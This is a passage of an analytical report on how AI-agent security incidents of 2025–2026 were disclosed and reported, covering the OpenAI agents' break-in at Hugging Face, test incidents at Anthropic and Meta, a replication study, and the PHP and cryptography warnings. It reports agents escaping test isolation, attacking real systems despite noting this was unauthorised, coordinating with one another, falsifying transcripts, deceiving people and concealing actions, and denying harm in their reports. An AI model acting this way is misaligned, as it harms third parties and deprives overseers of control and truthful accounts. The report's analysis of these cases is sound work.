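On 13 November 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced that hackers had used its programming agent, Claude Code, against about thirty companies and government agencies, and had succeeded in "a small number of cases". Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. It estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. Anthropic believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention".

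Anthropic admitted that Claude had sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret. A day later it corrected its claim about the attack's speed from "thousands of requests per second" to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". If "multiple" means about five, the first figure was at least 400 times too high.

Security researchers complained mainly about missing evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, objected that Anthropic's report gave no indicators of compromise and described only ready-made techniques that existing tools could detect (CyberScoop, *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). The Stack contrasted the report with one that the security firm Volexity had published a month earlier, which also described suspected Chinese hackers who used AI but included the technical traces. Yann LeCun, chief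 AI scientist at Meta, which competes with Anthropic, attacked Anthropic's motives instead. He told Senator Chris Murphy that the senator was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies that asked for them.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and other partners, which could then check whether the same hackers had targeted them. Everyone else had to trust Anthropic's account, including its claim of a Chinese connection, for which Klein said he could not reveal all the evidence.

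The 80% to 90% figure is harder to defend, because the announcement does not say what it is a percentage of. It cannot be a share of actions, since half a dozen human decisions among thousands of requests would put the AI's share above 99%. It might be a share of labour, since Klein told CyberScoop that the job would otherwise have taken about ten people, so a single operator would have saved 90% of the work. But that leaves out the work of building the software framework that ran the attacks, which people had to do and which Klein called the hardest part. He also said that a person reviewed Claude's results before it moved from finding targets to attacking them, and that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". By his description, the claim that it ran "without substantial human intervention" was an overstatement.

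Reporters also introduced errors. CyberScoop's article, though sceptical about the AI's autonomy, said the hackers had breached at least 30 organisations, although Anthropic had reported about 30 attempts and few successes.

Eight months later, an agent-driven break-in at the company Hugging Face gave the sceptics new evidence to consider. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called it one of the first documented cases of an agent driving a cyberattack. No person directed that attack, so Anthropic was right in its general warning that agents would soon be able to carry out long intrusions. The Hugging Face case cannot confirm the details of the earlier one, in which the attackers used older models and checked their work between steps.

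### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download, announced that an intruder had entered part of its systems and that an autonomous agent system had driven the attack "end to end". Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) drew on the company's own log of more than 17,000 events from the attack. The intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no tampering with the models it offers to the public. It had reported the attack to the police and was still checking whether customers' data was affected. It advised users to replace their access tokens.

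This warning was careful because Hugging Face separated what it had found from what it did not know, mainly which AI model was behind the attack. The company suggested that it was either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an open model without safeguards, but neither suggestion was right.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) revealed that the intruders were its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The company had been testing their hacking ability on ExploitGym, with some safeguards reduced, when they got past the isolation meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and wrote that all the evidence suggested the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and had gone to Hugging Face for the answers.

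Outsiders could check little of this. Hugging Face knew what had happened on its own machines, but only OpenAI knew what had happened before that. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that neither company had given the exact date of the attack and that AI executives were demanding more details. Hugging Face then published a 23-page technical timeline, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post (Forlini, 2026). In those bullet points, OpenAI disclosed for the first time that its models had also used accounts on four other services.

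OpenAI's first post credited its security team with discovering the anomalous activity "internally", which was true but easy to misread. The team did receive an internal alert, but on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes a less flattering version from a talk by OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. According to the talk, OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI had taken three weeks to give an in-depth account, and Forlini (2026) wrote in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* that the affair was costing the company millions.

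### Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day, and published the results a week later. Among 141,006 test runs where Claude could have reached the internet, the company found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which a model had broken into an outside organisation's real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access. The connection was actually open, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a firm that helps AI companies run such tests.

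Three different models were involved, and they behaved differently when signs appeared that their targets were real:

- Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company, and continued. It reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
- Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then reasoned its way back to believing in the simulation, partly because the systems showed the year 2026. Fifteen real computers ran the malicious software that it published.
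- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic found this order somewhat encouraging, but acknowledged that three uncontrolled cases cannot establish that newer models behave better. It also judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. A later Anthropic report put more weight on the models' behaviour. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the report named two faults: "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is doing, and "recklessness", in which it keeps trying to solve a task even when that could cause harm.

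Meta's disclosure, dated 5 August, gave much less detail. Fortune (2026) reports that The Information, a technology news site, broke the story and Meta confirmed it. In a statement quoted in Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that a mistake by Irregular had given a model internet access and that the model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service". Meta did not name the victim. Unnamed sources in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* added that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had made changes to the victim's internal systems. Huo (2026) called Meta's statement "very brief and vague" in the public radio report *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*.

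Two days later the US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, describing an "autonomous attack" and questioning whether Meta could contain its models. Irregular had told Reuters that the incident was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed, and that it involved no escape from isolation and no "sophisticated cyber action". Both descriptions could be accurate, since a model can carry out a simple attack by itself over a connection that someone left open. But Meta had published too little for outsiders to judge how serious the incident was.

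Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had meanwhile disclosed another case. During a test on 28 July, Mythos 5 used a fake identity to deceive people, broke into a system and tried to conceal what it had done, according to ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026). This time the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes. ABC also pointed out that only OpenAI's models had got out of a closed test, while in every other case somebody had connected the model to the internet, deliberately or by mistake. The quick succession of stories tended to hide this difference.

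### The full account of 26 August

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, together with a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The most damaging admission was that OpenAI had seen earlier signs of trouble. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet when it should have done neither. The people who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant the agent's behaviour in May was, and the tests resumed.

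OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI tuned its monitoring during the investigation to catch the kinds of behaviour that had occurred.

Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own investigation the same day. They had spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI did not pay them, but gave them about $400,000 of free access to its models for the analysis. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which were meant to work separately, had sent each other more than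 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

Wijk and colleagues also corrected OpenAI's July statement that the agents broke in to get the answers to the test. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers. But they believed that the automatic scorer would also check whether they had obtained them in the intended way, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the agents could have gained nothing from the break-in.

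The researchers stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that their investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, which excluded the early signs in May and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own network. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. There was so much material that the researchers relied on "often-unreliable" AI agents to read much of it. Some of the evidence was also suspect, because the agents under investigation had made small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts. The researchers also admit that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing.

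OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it had given the agents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noticed the omission and got no reply when she asked about it. Without the instructions, outsiders cannot tell how clearly OpenAI had marked the limits of the task, which is important to the argument over whether the agents had gone "rogue".

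### Did the agents go "rogue"?

Many journalists used the word "rogue" from the start. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) attributed the word to OpenAI, but OpenAI's post did not contain it. The Associated Press mentioned James Cameron, the director of *The Terminator*, and wrote of a "told-you-so moment" for researchers who had warned of a threat to humanity. Axios used a plainer headline, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

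The computer scientist Cal Newport, who collected several of the more alarming lines, replied that there had been no rogue agent. In his view, ExploitGym exists to test whether AI can break into computers, so a system that did so was behaving as designed. He blamed OpenAI's "sloppiness", citing a Financial Times report that the company had ignored warnings of such an incident in its race with Anthropic. In the Live Science article *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*, Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity, compared the models to a dog told to fetch a ball, which will go to the park if someone leaves the garden gate open and the nearest ball is there.

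Newport was right about the carelessness, and the August account contained more evidence of it than he had when he wrote. But neither his explanation nor Buckley's fits what the agents wrote before they acted. One noted that it was attacking an outside company, perhaps beyond the scope of its task, and added, "This is arguably unauthorized," but went on anyway. Another wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, paused, and then continued when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical."

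The agents' written reasoning shows that they had enough information to recognise the problem, though it does not prove that they understood permission as a person would. The refusals show that the task did not force them to attack. Some agents had stopped working on their own tasks to help the group. Forlini's July article had claimed that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", partly because the agent had only simulated its most destructive commands. That was a reasonable inference from the victim's logs, which did not contain the agents' reasoning.

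"Rogue" also misleadingly suggests a machine with hostile aims of its own, which neither August report describes. Luccioni and LaCroix object that the word shifts blame away from the company. In this case, the company had reduced the safeguards, set tasks that may have been impossible and missed the early signs. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. If that finding is right, the set-up mattered at least as much as the model.

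Part of the disagreement is over what "rogue" means. *Scientific American*'s *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, published on 22 July, also said that the agent "ran amok". But the only independent expert it quoted, Philip Torr of Oxford, said that the model "wasn't malicious" and was doing what it had been optimised to do.

The second, Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, said that the word "rogue", used in headlines about the incident, suggests rebellion or malice. It did not mention that the magazine had used the word in a headline of its own. It asked two experts whether the word was accurate. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, said "It's not gone rogue", because the agent had done what it was asked, by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said it was "definitely rogue" in the sense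 that it had gone far beyond what OpenAI intended. He added that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

The second article is a much better guide because it explains the disagreement and reports how limited the known damage was. It still described a single agent looking for test answers, because that was the motive OpenAI had given in its July post. The post had not mentioned hundreds of agents working together, which the company had not yet found or disclosed. The August account favours Hobbhahn's side of the argument, though a headline is too short to include his definition.

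Reporters did not apply the word "rogue" evenly either. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) referred to OpenAI's "rogue models" but said only that Anthropic's had "hacked" their targets. The difference has some basis, since OpenAI's agents got past a barrier and Anthropic's had an open connection. But Opus 4.7 also carried on after identifying its target as real, the behaviour that makes "rogue" tempting in OpenAI's case. The experiment on human-like language by Hou and colleagues did not test the word, so its effect on readers' opinions is unknown.

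OpenAI's agents broke into another company without permission during a poorly monitored test. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a restrained account written for security staff, identifies the attack's speed and autonomy as what was new and recommends mostly familiar precautions. The incident still matters despite the limited damage, because it was a near miss, as the Morris worm was.

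### Rebuilding the incidents

In November 2026, Wang, Alam and colleagues at Texas A&M University checked such stories more directly in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They collected 253 reports of incidents involving AI agents and rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline, some more than once, for a total of 108 replications. They ran current models in each rebuilt environment and, in nearly every case, also in a matched control that lacked only the cause blamed in the report. A program then checked whether harm had occurred, so the result did not depend on the agent's own account.

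In one case, in July 2025, Replit's programming agent deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had forbidden any changes. According to the report, this happened because the agent's development work and the live website shared a database. In the replication, an agent has to fix a small fault in an application, and running the usual tests wipes 1,206 live records. In the control, the same tests use a temporary database. The models wiped the records in about half of the replication sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions, which supports the report's explanation. However, when the researchers ran the scenario three times in each of two commercial programming agents, both asked for permission and deleted nothing.

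The study reproduced the reported harm in 96 of 108 replications (89%). Five current models, with three attempts each, reproduced 57 (53%) in the main runs, where a single harmful session was enough to count. For the other 51, the researchers brought in older or weaker models, which reproduced 23. They reproduced another 16 after changes such as allowing more time or restoring a detail of the product. The share of sessions in which the five current models caused harm is a better measure of how current agents behave. It ranged from 18% to 33%, compared with at most 1% in the controls.

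A successful replication shows that the reported cause can produce the harm, but not that it did so in the original incident. A report may still be true if replication fails, because it may have left out something from the original conversation. For the Hugging Face incident, the researchers could not rebuild the break-in and tested only the first step. Of 35 agents that could not finish their task, 11 asked for help on a message board that nobody had told them to use.

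They also tested warnings given to the agents. A note that named the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests would delete the live database, cut the share of sessions that ended in harm to 1 in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% for the other models. With a neutral note of the same length, the share stayed between 83% and 98%. A note that named the hazard without the consequence helped less.

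Of the 199 incidents in the catalogue that met the study's criteria, 72 had caused harm in real use, and 62 of those (86%) involved no attacker. Typically the agent did what its task required but missed an ordinary hazard, such as a file path that led to live data. One assistant was told only to suggest deletions, but it lost track of that instruction and deleted more than 200 e-mails. By contrast, 88 of the 89 attacks that researchers staged on commercial products involved an adversary, usually one who hid instructions in text that the agent would read. That technique accounted for only 2 of the 72 cases of real harm.

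The Hugging Face break-in, which Wang and colleagues call the most widely covered incident in their catalogue, fits this pattern only in part. Nobody was directing the agents, but unusually, the agents had recognised that they might be crossing a line. Of the 72 cases of real harm, 10 were breaches of containment and 32 involved lost data. A reader who followed only the biggest stories would expect Chinese espionage and agents escaping containment, and might not think to keep an agent away from the only copy of important files, such as family photographs.

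Nobody has compared the number of headlines with the number of incidents, so this comparison rests on a few prominent stories. The catalogue also gives every case the same weight, as infection counts did for viruses, even though a lost folder is much less serious than a coordinated attack by 700 agents. Journalists can reasonably give the rarer event more space, but they have less justification for blaming an agent for something that people did. One headline claimed that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. In all, the researchers had to correct 76 of their 253 records, usually to fix a number, a date or the name of a model.

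### What companies choose to disclose

Any list of incidents includes only those that someone noticed and decided to publish. Platformer points out that American law did not require OpenAI to release as much detail as it did. A company can therefore choose when to disclose an incident, how to describe it and what evidence to release, and a company that publishes nothing will look safer than one that reports its failures.

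The number of known incidents also depends on how hard a company looks for them. Anthropic reported three in July, and in August it found a fourth, which had happened in January. By then it had scanned about 481 million transcripts and picked out 9.2 million for closer review. Its total rose because it had searched more, and few developers have the resources to do the same. The Next Web also reports that researchers had alleged OpenAI's agents used at least ten websites that the company had not disclosed. Europe's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, but only once they know about them.

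For the same reason, counts of incidents are a poor way to rank companies. Anthropic's products appear in 53 of the incidents Wang and colleagues collected, OpenAI's in 50 and Google's in 22. The researchers think these numbers probably reflect how many users each company has and how open those users are. The companies' openness presumably matters too.

Even published reports often omit what an outsider would need to test them. Few reports in the catalogue named the model and its version, and few included its instructions, the earlier conversation or the information it had just received. The agent's own summary is a poor substitute for these details, since Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions in the replications. That is one argument for giving independent assessors access to the full records.

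Victims cannot always supply the missing evidence. Hugging Face had detected its intruder and kept a detailed log, so it could publish evidence before OpenAI knew it was responsible. But by the time of its July report, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations its models had broken into, and neither had noticed the break-in.

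## What carries over to warnings about AI agents

Lessons from Y2K or the Michelangelo virus apply to AI agents only where the hazards are similar. Some differences weaken a lesson, and others make it more important.

### Testing the comparison

Y2K had a fixed date, so everyone knew soon after 1 January 2000 that the predictions of collapse had been wrong. Warnings about AI agents have no such date, so a year without a disaster is only weak evidence that agents are safe. People who warn about agents therefore have more reason to set a date by which their predictions can be judged.

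The date fault was also easy to test for. A technician set the clock forward, and a device that passed in March 1999 would pass again in December if nobody had altered it. An agent, however, can do harm in one session and behave well in the next. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt real incidents, current models did harm in only 18% to 33% of sessions, although every session contained the hazard. If the true rate is 25%, three trials will all be harmless 42% of the time (0.75³), and it takes 11 trials to bring the chance of seeing no harm below 5%. At a rate of 1%, it takes about 300. Testing has to start again when the company releases a new model. Ross Anderson could reach a sound conclusion from one inspection of Cambridge University's equipment, but an inspection of an agent covers only one version with one set of permissions. Checking your own equipment is therefore less reassuring than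 it was in 1999, and a failure report is of little use unless it includes the version and settings.

John Quiggin could recommend fixing most systems only after they failed, partly because nobody was looking for tills with the Y2K date fault to attack. His advice still works for many agent failures that involve no attacker, because a firm with good backups can often correct them afterwards. Waiting is reckless when attackers are involved. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) reports that attackers were using a flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites, about 90 minutes after its emergency repair on 17 July 2026.

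An engineer who found a date fault in 1998 could publish every detail without making it worse, but attackers can use a detailed account of a security flaw to exploit it. This makes it harder to follow the old lesson that a warning should come with checkable evidence.

IBM could measure how common viruses were because it knew how many PCs it was monitoring. AI companies are in an even better position, since they can keep records of what their agents did. Anthropic's search in July 2026 found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate comes from hacking tests and is a poor guide to ordinary use, but most virus figures had no denominator. However, only the AI company can see across all its customers, whereas companies with infected PCs could count their own infections. A count may also describe a model that the company has already replaced. Both problems strengthen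 the case for letting outsiders check the figures.

The old scares offer almost no guidance on warnings that humans could permanently lose control of AI. People were able to count and repair the damage after every alarm from 1983 to 2000, but nobody could learn from a permanent loss of control after it happened. People who give such warnings can still make testable claims about the steps that would come first, such as a model getting past a certain kind of barrier.

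### Rules for a useful warning

Anyone issuing a warning should give a range, say which part is most likely and explain where the numbers came from. The evidence for this is strong. John McAfee gave a range for Michelangelo and left reporters to pick a figure, and the Pentagon's count of break-ins became less persuasive once people learned how officials had arrived at it. In the road-salting experiment, students made better decisions when they saw the probability of ice, although the stakes were small.

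Observed harm, test results and forecasts belong in separate sentences. Forecasts of how many embedded chips would fail in 2000 were far higher than later test results. Researchers mostly test AI agents by staging attacks, but most real harm from agents involves no attacker, so combining the two gives a false picture of ordinary risk. Good evidence shows that mixing the three misleads people about the size of a risk, but nobody seems to have tested whether readers understand a warning better when it separates them.

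The best evidence supports naming the conditions under which the harm occurs. In Wang and colleagues' replications, the harm almost disappeared once they removed the reported cause. A warning that omits these conditions frightens people who are safe and doesn't tell people at risk what to check.

People who issue a warning should also say what would show it wrong, and by when. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) covers an open letter of 27 August in which more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. The signatories predicted a growing number of increasingly complicated attacks in the months ahead, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Their warning is more specific than Leon Panetta's "cyber Pearl Harbor" because they gave a rough date and asked people to secure critical systems. But a "growing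 number" is hard to refute without a starting count. A forecast that the number of confirmed attacks on hospitals would double by August 2027 could be shown false. This rule rests on logic more than on experiments, and the drawback is that anyone who names a date will sometimes be wrong in public. The weather studies suggest that a few false alarms don't usually destroy an audience's trust.

A warning should describe what the agent did before suggesting why. Outside investigators had to correct OpenAI's July account of why its agents attacked Hugging Face, but not its statement that the agents had broken in. Similarly, Americans who blamed the Datacrime virus on Norwegian terrorists were guessing. The support for this rule is moderate, since it comes from a handful of cases. Hou and colleagues found that human-like wording hardly changed readers' opinions, so the rule probably improves accuracy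 more than it calms the public. Why the agent acted still matters to the engineers who have to prevent a repeat.

A warning should recommend an action, preferably one worth taking even if the warning is wrong about the size of the danger. During the Datacrime scare, that action was making backups. For agents, the equivalent is keeping a copy of important files where the agent cannot reach it. The evidence for pairing warnings with actions is moderate. The warning cards that Zhou and colleagues tested lowered trust in chatbots without making people surer when to rely on them, which suggests that worry alone does not help people decide what to do.

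Finally, whoever gave the warning should report afterwards what it prevented and how they know. Most Americans at first credited the Y2K repairs with preventing problems, but later remembered the threat as exaggerated. Nobody knows whether a proper comparison of firms that did and did not prepare would have preserved the repair effort's reputation, so the support for this rule as a way to keep credibility is weak. The support is much stronger for using it to learn which precautions to drop.

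### Sandman's advice from 1999

Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, published 15 points of advice in 1999 for organisations that had to talk about Y2K, and several match these rules. He recommended describing a worst case so bad that the speaker would bet heavily against anything worse, then a likelier case that was not too rosy. The likelier case matters because McAfee's figure of five million would easily have qualified as a worst case.

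Sandman also wanted advice at three levels: a recommended precaution, a stronger one for people who were really worried, and a minimum for those who thought it was all "a tempest in a teapot". His levels matched the advice to how worried people were. Using the cost-loss rule would match it to what they stood to lose, which is better when the two differ, but either approach is better than giving everyone the same advice.

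His most useful addition is to let people watch the repairs. He argued that public tests are more credible than announcements about secret ones, and that early failures make later successes believable. An AI company could publish the tests its agent failed as well as the ones it passed. He also warned that publicists want to imply too much safety and lawyers want to guarantee nothing, and advised organisations to "imply less, guarantee more". Following that advice would have answered Anderson's complaint about suppliers' letters.

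Sandman was wrong that public concern could only increase as 1 January approached. Gallup's polls show that it fell. He also thought that reassurance tends to alarm people, which is hard to reconcile with that fall, since officials were becoming more reassuring at the time. He might answer that people had seen the repairs being made. His claim that people rarely panic when properly warned fits the polls better, because the share who had withdrawn a large amount of cash, or planned to, also fell.

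He based his advice on professional experience and wrote it for organisations fixing their own problems. He did not suggest stating what would prove a warning wrong, or reporting afterwards what the work had achieved.

### Two headlines about one failure

Suppose a chain of eight veterinary clinics uses an AI agent to manage its appointments. A manager tells it to remove duplicates, and it deletes 3,400 appointments. Staff restore all but 90 from a backup. A news website runs the headline "Rogue AI wipes out vets' records, and your hospital could be next". The agent's maker issues a statement headed "Brief calendar glitch resolved, no animals harmed".

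The first headline supplies a motive and turns one event into a forecast about hospitals. The second omits the lost appointments and gives other customers no reason to check their own calendars. A better headline would be "AI agent deletes 3,400 vet appointments, 90 of them for good", above a paragraph like this:

> An AI agent deleted 3,400 appointments at eight veterinary clinics on Tuesday, and staff could not recover 90 of them. A manager had asked it to remove duplicates. The clinics kept their test calendar and their live calendar in the same database. When the agent's maker repeated the task with the same version of the agent, it deleted live appointments in 11 of 40 trials with a shared database and in none of 40 with separate ones. The maker estimates from its support records that 50 to 200 other customers, most likely about 80, keep both calendars in one database. These customers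 should separate the calendars, or withdraw the agent's permission to delete, until an update arrives on 1 March. If the updated agent still deletes live appointments in the same trial, the repair has failed. The maker will publish the result and any further losses by 1 April.

A customer with separate databases can worry less, but 40 harmless trials are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%. A hospital manager learns what to look for, which the alarming headline didn't explain. The new headline is duller and will probably attract fewer readers. It also doesn't mention the shared database, which is covered in the paragraph below, so someone who reads only headlines will miss the most useful fact.

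### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The PHP and cryptography warnings of late 2026 are harder tests, because in both cases the people who knew most withheld details. About 70% of websites run on PHP, a programming language. Researchers, some of them using AI, had found two flaws in PHP, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a server.

Moussouris (2026) gives the timeline in *PHP2Shell*. The security firm Calif reported the first flaw on 11 August, and others followed. Everyone involved agreed to keep the details secret while the repairs were prepared. Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that the aim was to protect the biggest web hosts before the public release on 21 October. The flaws' catalogue numbers leaked the day before. Chainguard, a software supplier that had received the repairs in confidence, published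 them more than six hours early.

Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that attackers were already exploiting the flaws. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language, replied that it had found no working public exploit, and *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) argues that the reports Lorenc relied on are unreliable. But *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 17 October. Both sides may have been right, since attackers can use an exploit that nobody has published.

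Software flaws also seem to be getting harder to keep secret. In 2008, when Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that translates website names into addresses, he asked other researchers not to speculate, and the details stayed private until 13 days after the fixes came out. Lorenc said that after a researcher mentioned an upcoming PHP bug, his team used an AI model to find the same bugs that night. Moussouris writes that giving skilled people a hint amounts to disclosing the flaw.

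Judged by the rules, the official warning was good. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explained that an attack would work only "under the right conditions", one of which was a request that reached PHP's memory limit at exactly the wrong moment. It named the fixed versions and told everyone to update immediately. It also ended the secrecy by giving the technical details as soon as the fixes were public.

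Others described the size of the danger less carefully. Whittaker wrote of exploits "capable of taking out more than two-thirds of the web", as if attackers could enter every site that uses PHP. Ferreira's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) appeared on 4 November under a headline in which the exploit "ravages servers". Five days earlier, Whittaker had reported no initial wave of mass hacks and admitted that he had expected one. Arghire did describe "mass activity" soon after the release, but that can include many failed attempts, like the probes of Pentagon computers.

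Caution also caused disruption. Dowling (2026), in *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped*, notes that 32 British government services went offline, mostly as a precaution. By December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether it had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria". Fear of a rapid attack was reasonable after the WordPress attack in July, whatever happened next.

Whittaker credits the quiet outcome partly to secrecy and partly to the luck that the flaws were hard to exploit. The servers that nobody updated could help separate these explanations, as Italy did for Y2K. If most of them also escaped attack, the difficulty of exploiting the flaws probably mattered more than the secrecy. This comparison is weaker than the Y2K one, because attackers may not have tried those servers yet. Updated servers were not fully protected either. Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical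 RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the project had to correct an incomplete PHP2Shell repair on 19 November.

The best warning of the episode received much less attention. The Hacker News' *PHP Warns of Another Unpatched RCE Risk* (2026) reports that on 23 October the PHP project disclosed another flaw, which affected only applications with an unusual configuration. The project called the risk unlikely, told users which feature to turn off and promised a fix in the next routine release.

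An assurance that a risk is low needs an expiry date, just as a warning does. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation had found one of the two main flaws in 2024, but the repair stalled. According to Whittaker, the bugs found that year went unrepaired because nobody could exploit them. That judgement may have been correct at the time, but it no longer was once researchers had better AI tools.

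### The cryptography warning of December 2026

Most encryption on the web relies on RSA or elliptic curves, which depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. A powerful quantum computer could solve them, so NIST, the American standards agency, has approved "post-quantum" replacements, even though nobody has built such a computer. Organisations are slowly adopting these replacements.

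On 2 December 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. They wrote that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on the same day one of the three, the National Security Agency (NSA), urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the replacements. The two messages are compatible, although *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) concluded that the agencies couldn't agree. If the current cryptography will hold for several more years and replacing it takes just as long, there is no immediate danger, but there is good reason to start now. The NSA's notice, which *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes at length, adds that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to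 read later.

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They wrote that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not "an immediate threat to the public". They did not disclose their methods, the exact dates of discovery or which algorithms were affected.

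The statement's advice to adopt the new standards is good because quantum computers had already made doing so sensible, so it holds up even if the discovery turns out to be minor. The companies also moved up their own deadline by several years, to the first half of 2027, and such a demanding change is better evidence of their sincerity than strong wording.

The statement gives almost no detail about the size of the danger or the conditions under which it would arise. A reader cannot tell whether an attacker would need a laptop for an afternoon or a government's computers for a year. The statement also gives no date by which the danger might become serious, and no result that would show the warning to be wrong.

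In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and said people need not worry about their bank accounts. He also said that people who use reputable services and automatic updates would get the improvement without doing anything.

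Whitehouse's confirmation is evidence that the flaw exists, but weaker evidence of how serious it is. The NCSC had heard about the flaw from its American partner through classified channels, and he did not name the algorithms either. The NCSC called for "urgent action" in its guidance but kept its deadline for the highest-priority systems at the end of 2030, three and a half years later than the deadline the two companies had set themselves. People who have not been told the secret details cannot judge which deadline fits the danger.

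Other people guessed what was affected. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, which had been briefed, advised everyone to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that the problem was probably in 256-bit elliptic curves and that RSA might be fine for now. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the notices. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) collects these views and fears that panic will produce a Y2K-style upgrade without Y2K's years of planning and testing. Botched repairs did some of the damage in 2000, so a vague warning can do real harm if it leads to rushed upgrades.

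Journalists had to paraphrase statements that contained little detail, and some went further than the text. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, opened by saying that the government thought AI was "getting closer to cracking the encryption that underpins all of modern life". Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, was instead too reassuring. He wrote that the companies had said the findings were not "on the cusp of breaking encryption standards", but their statement contains no such assurance. Johnson was right that the lack of detail had left room for speculation.

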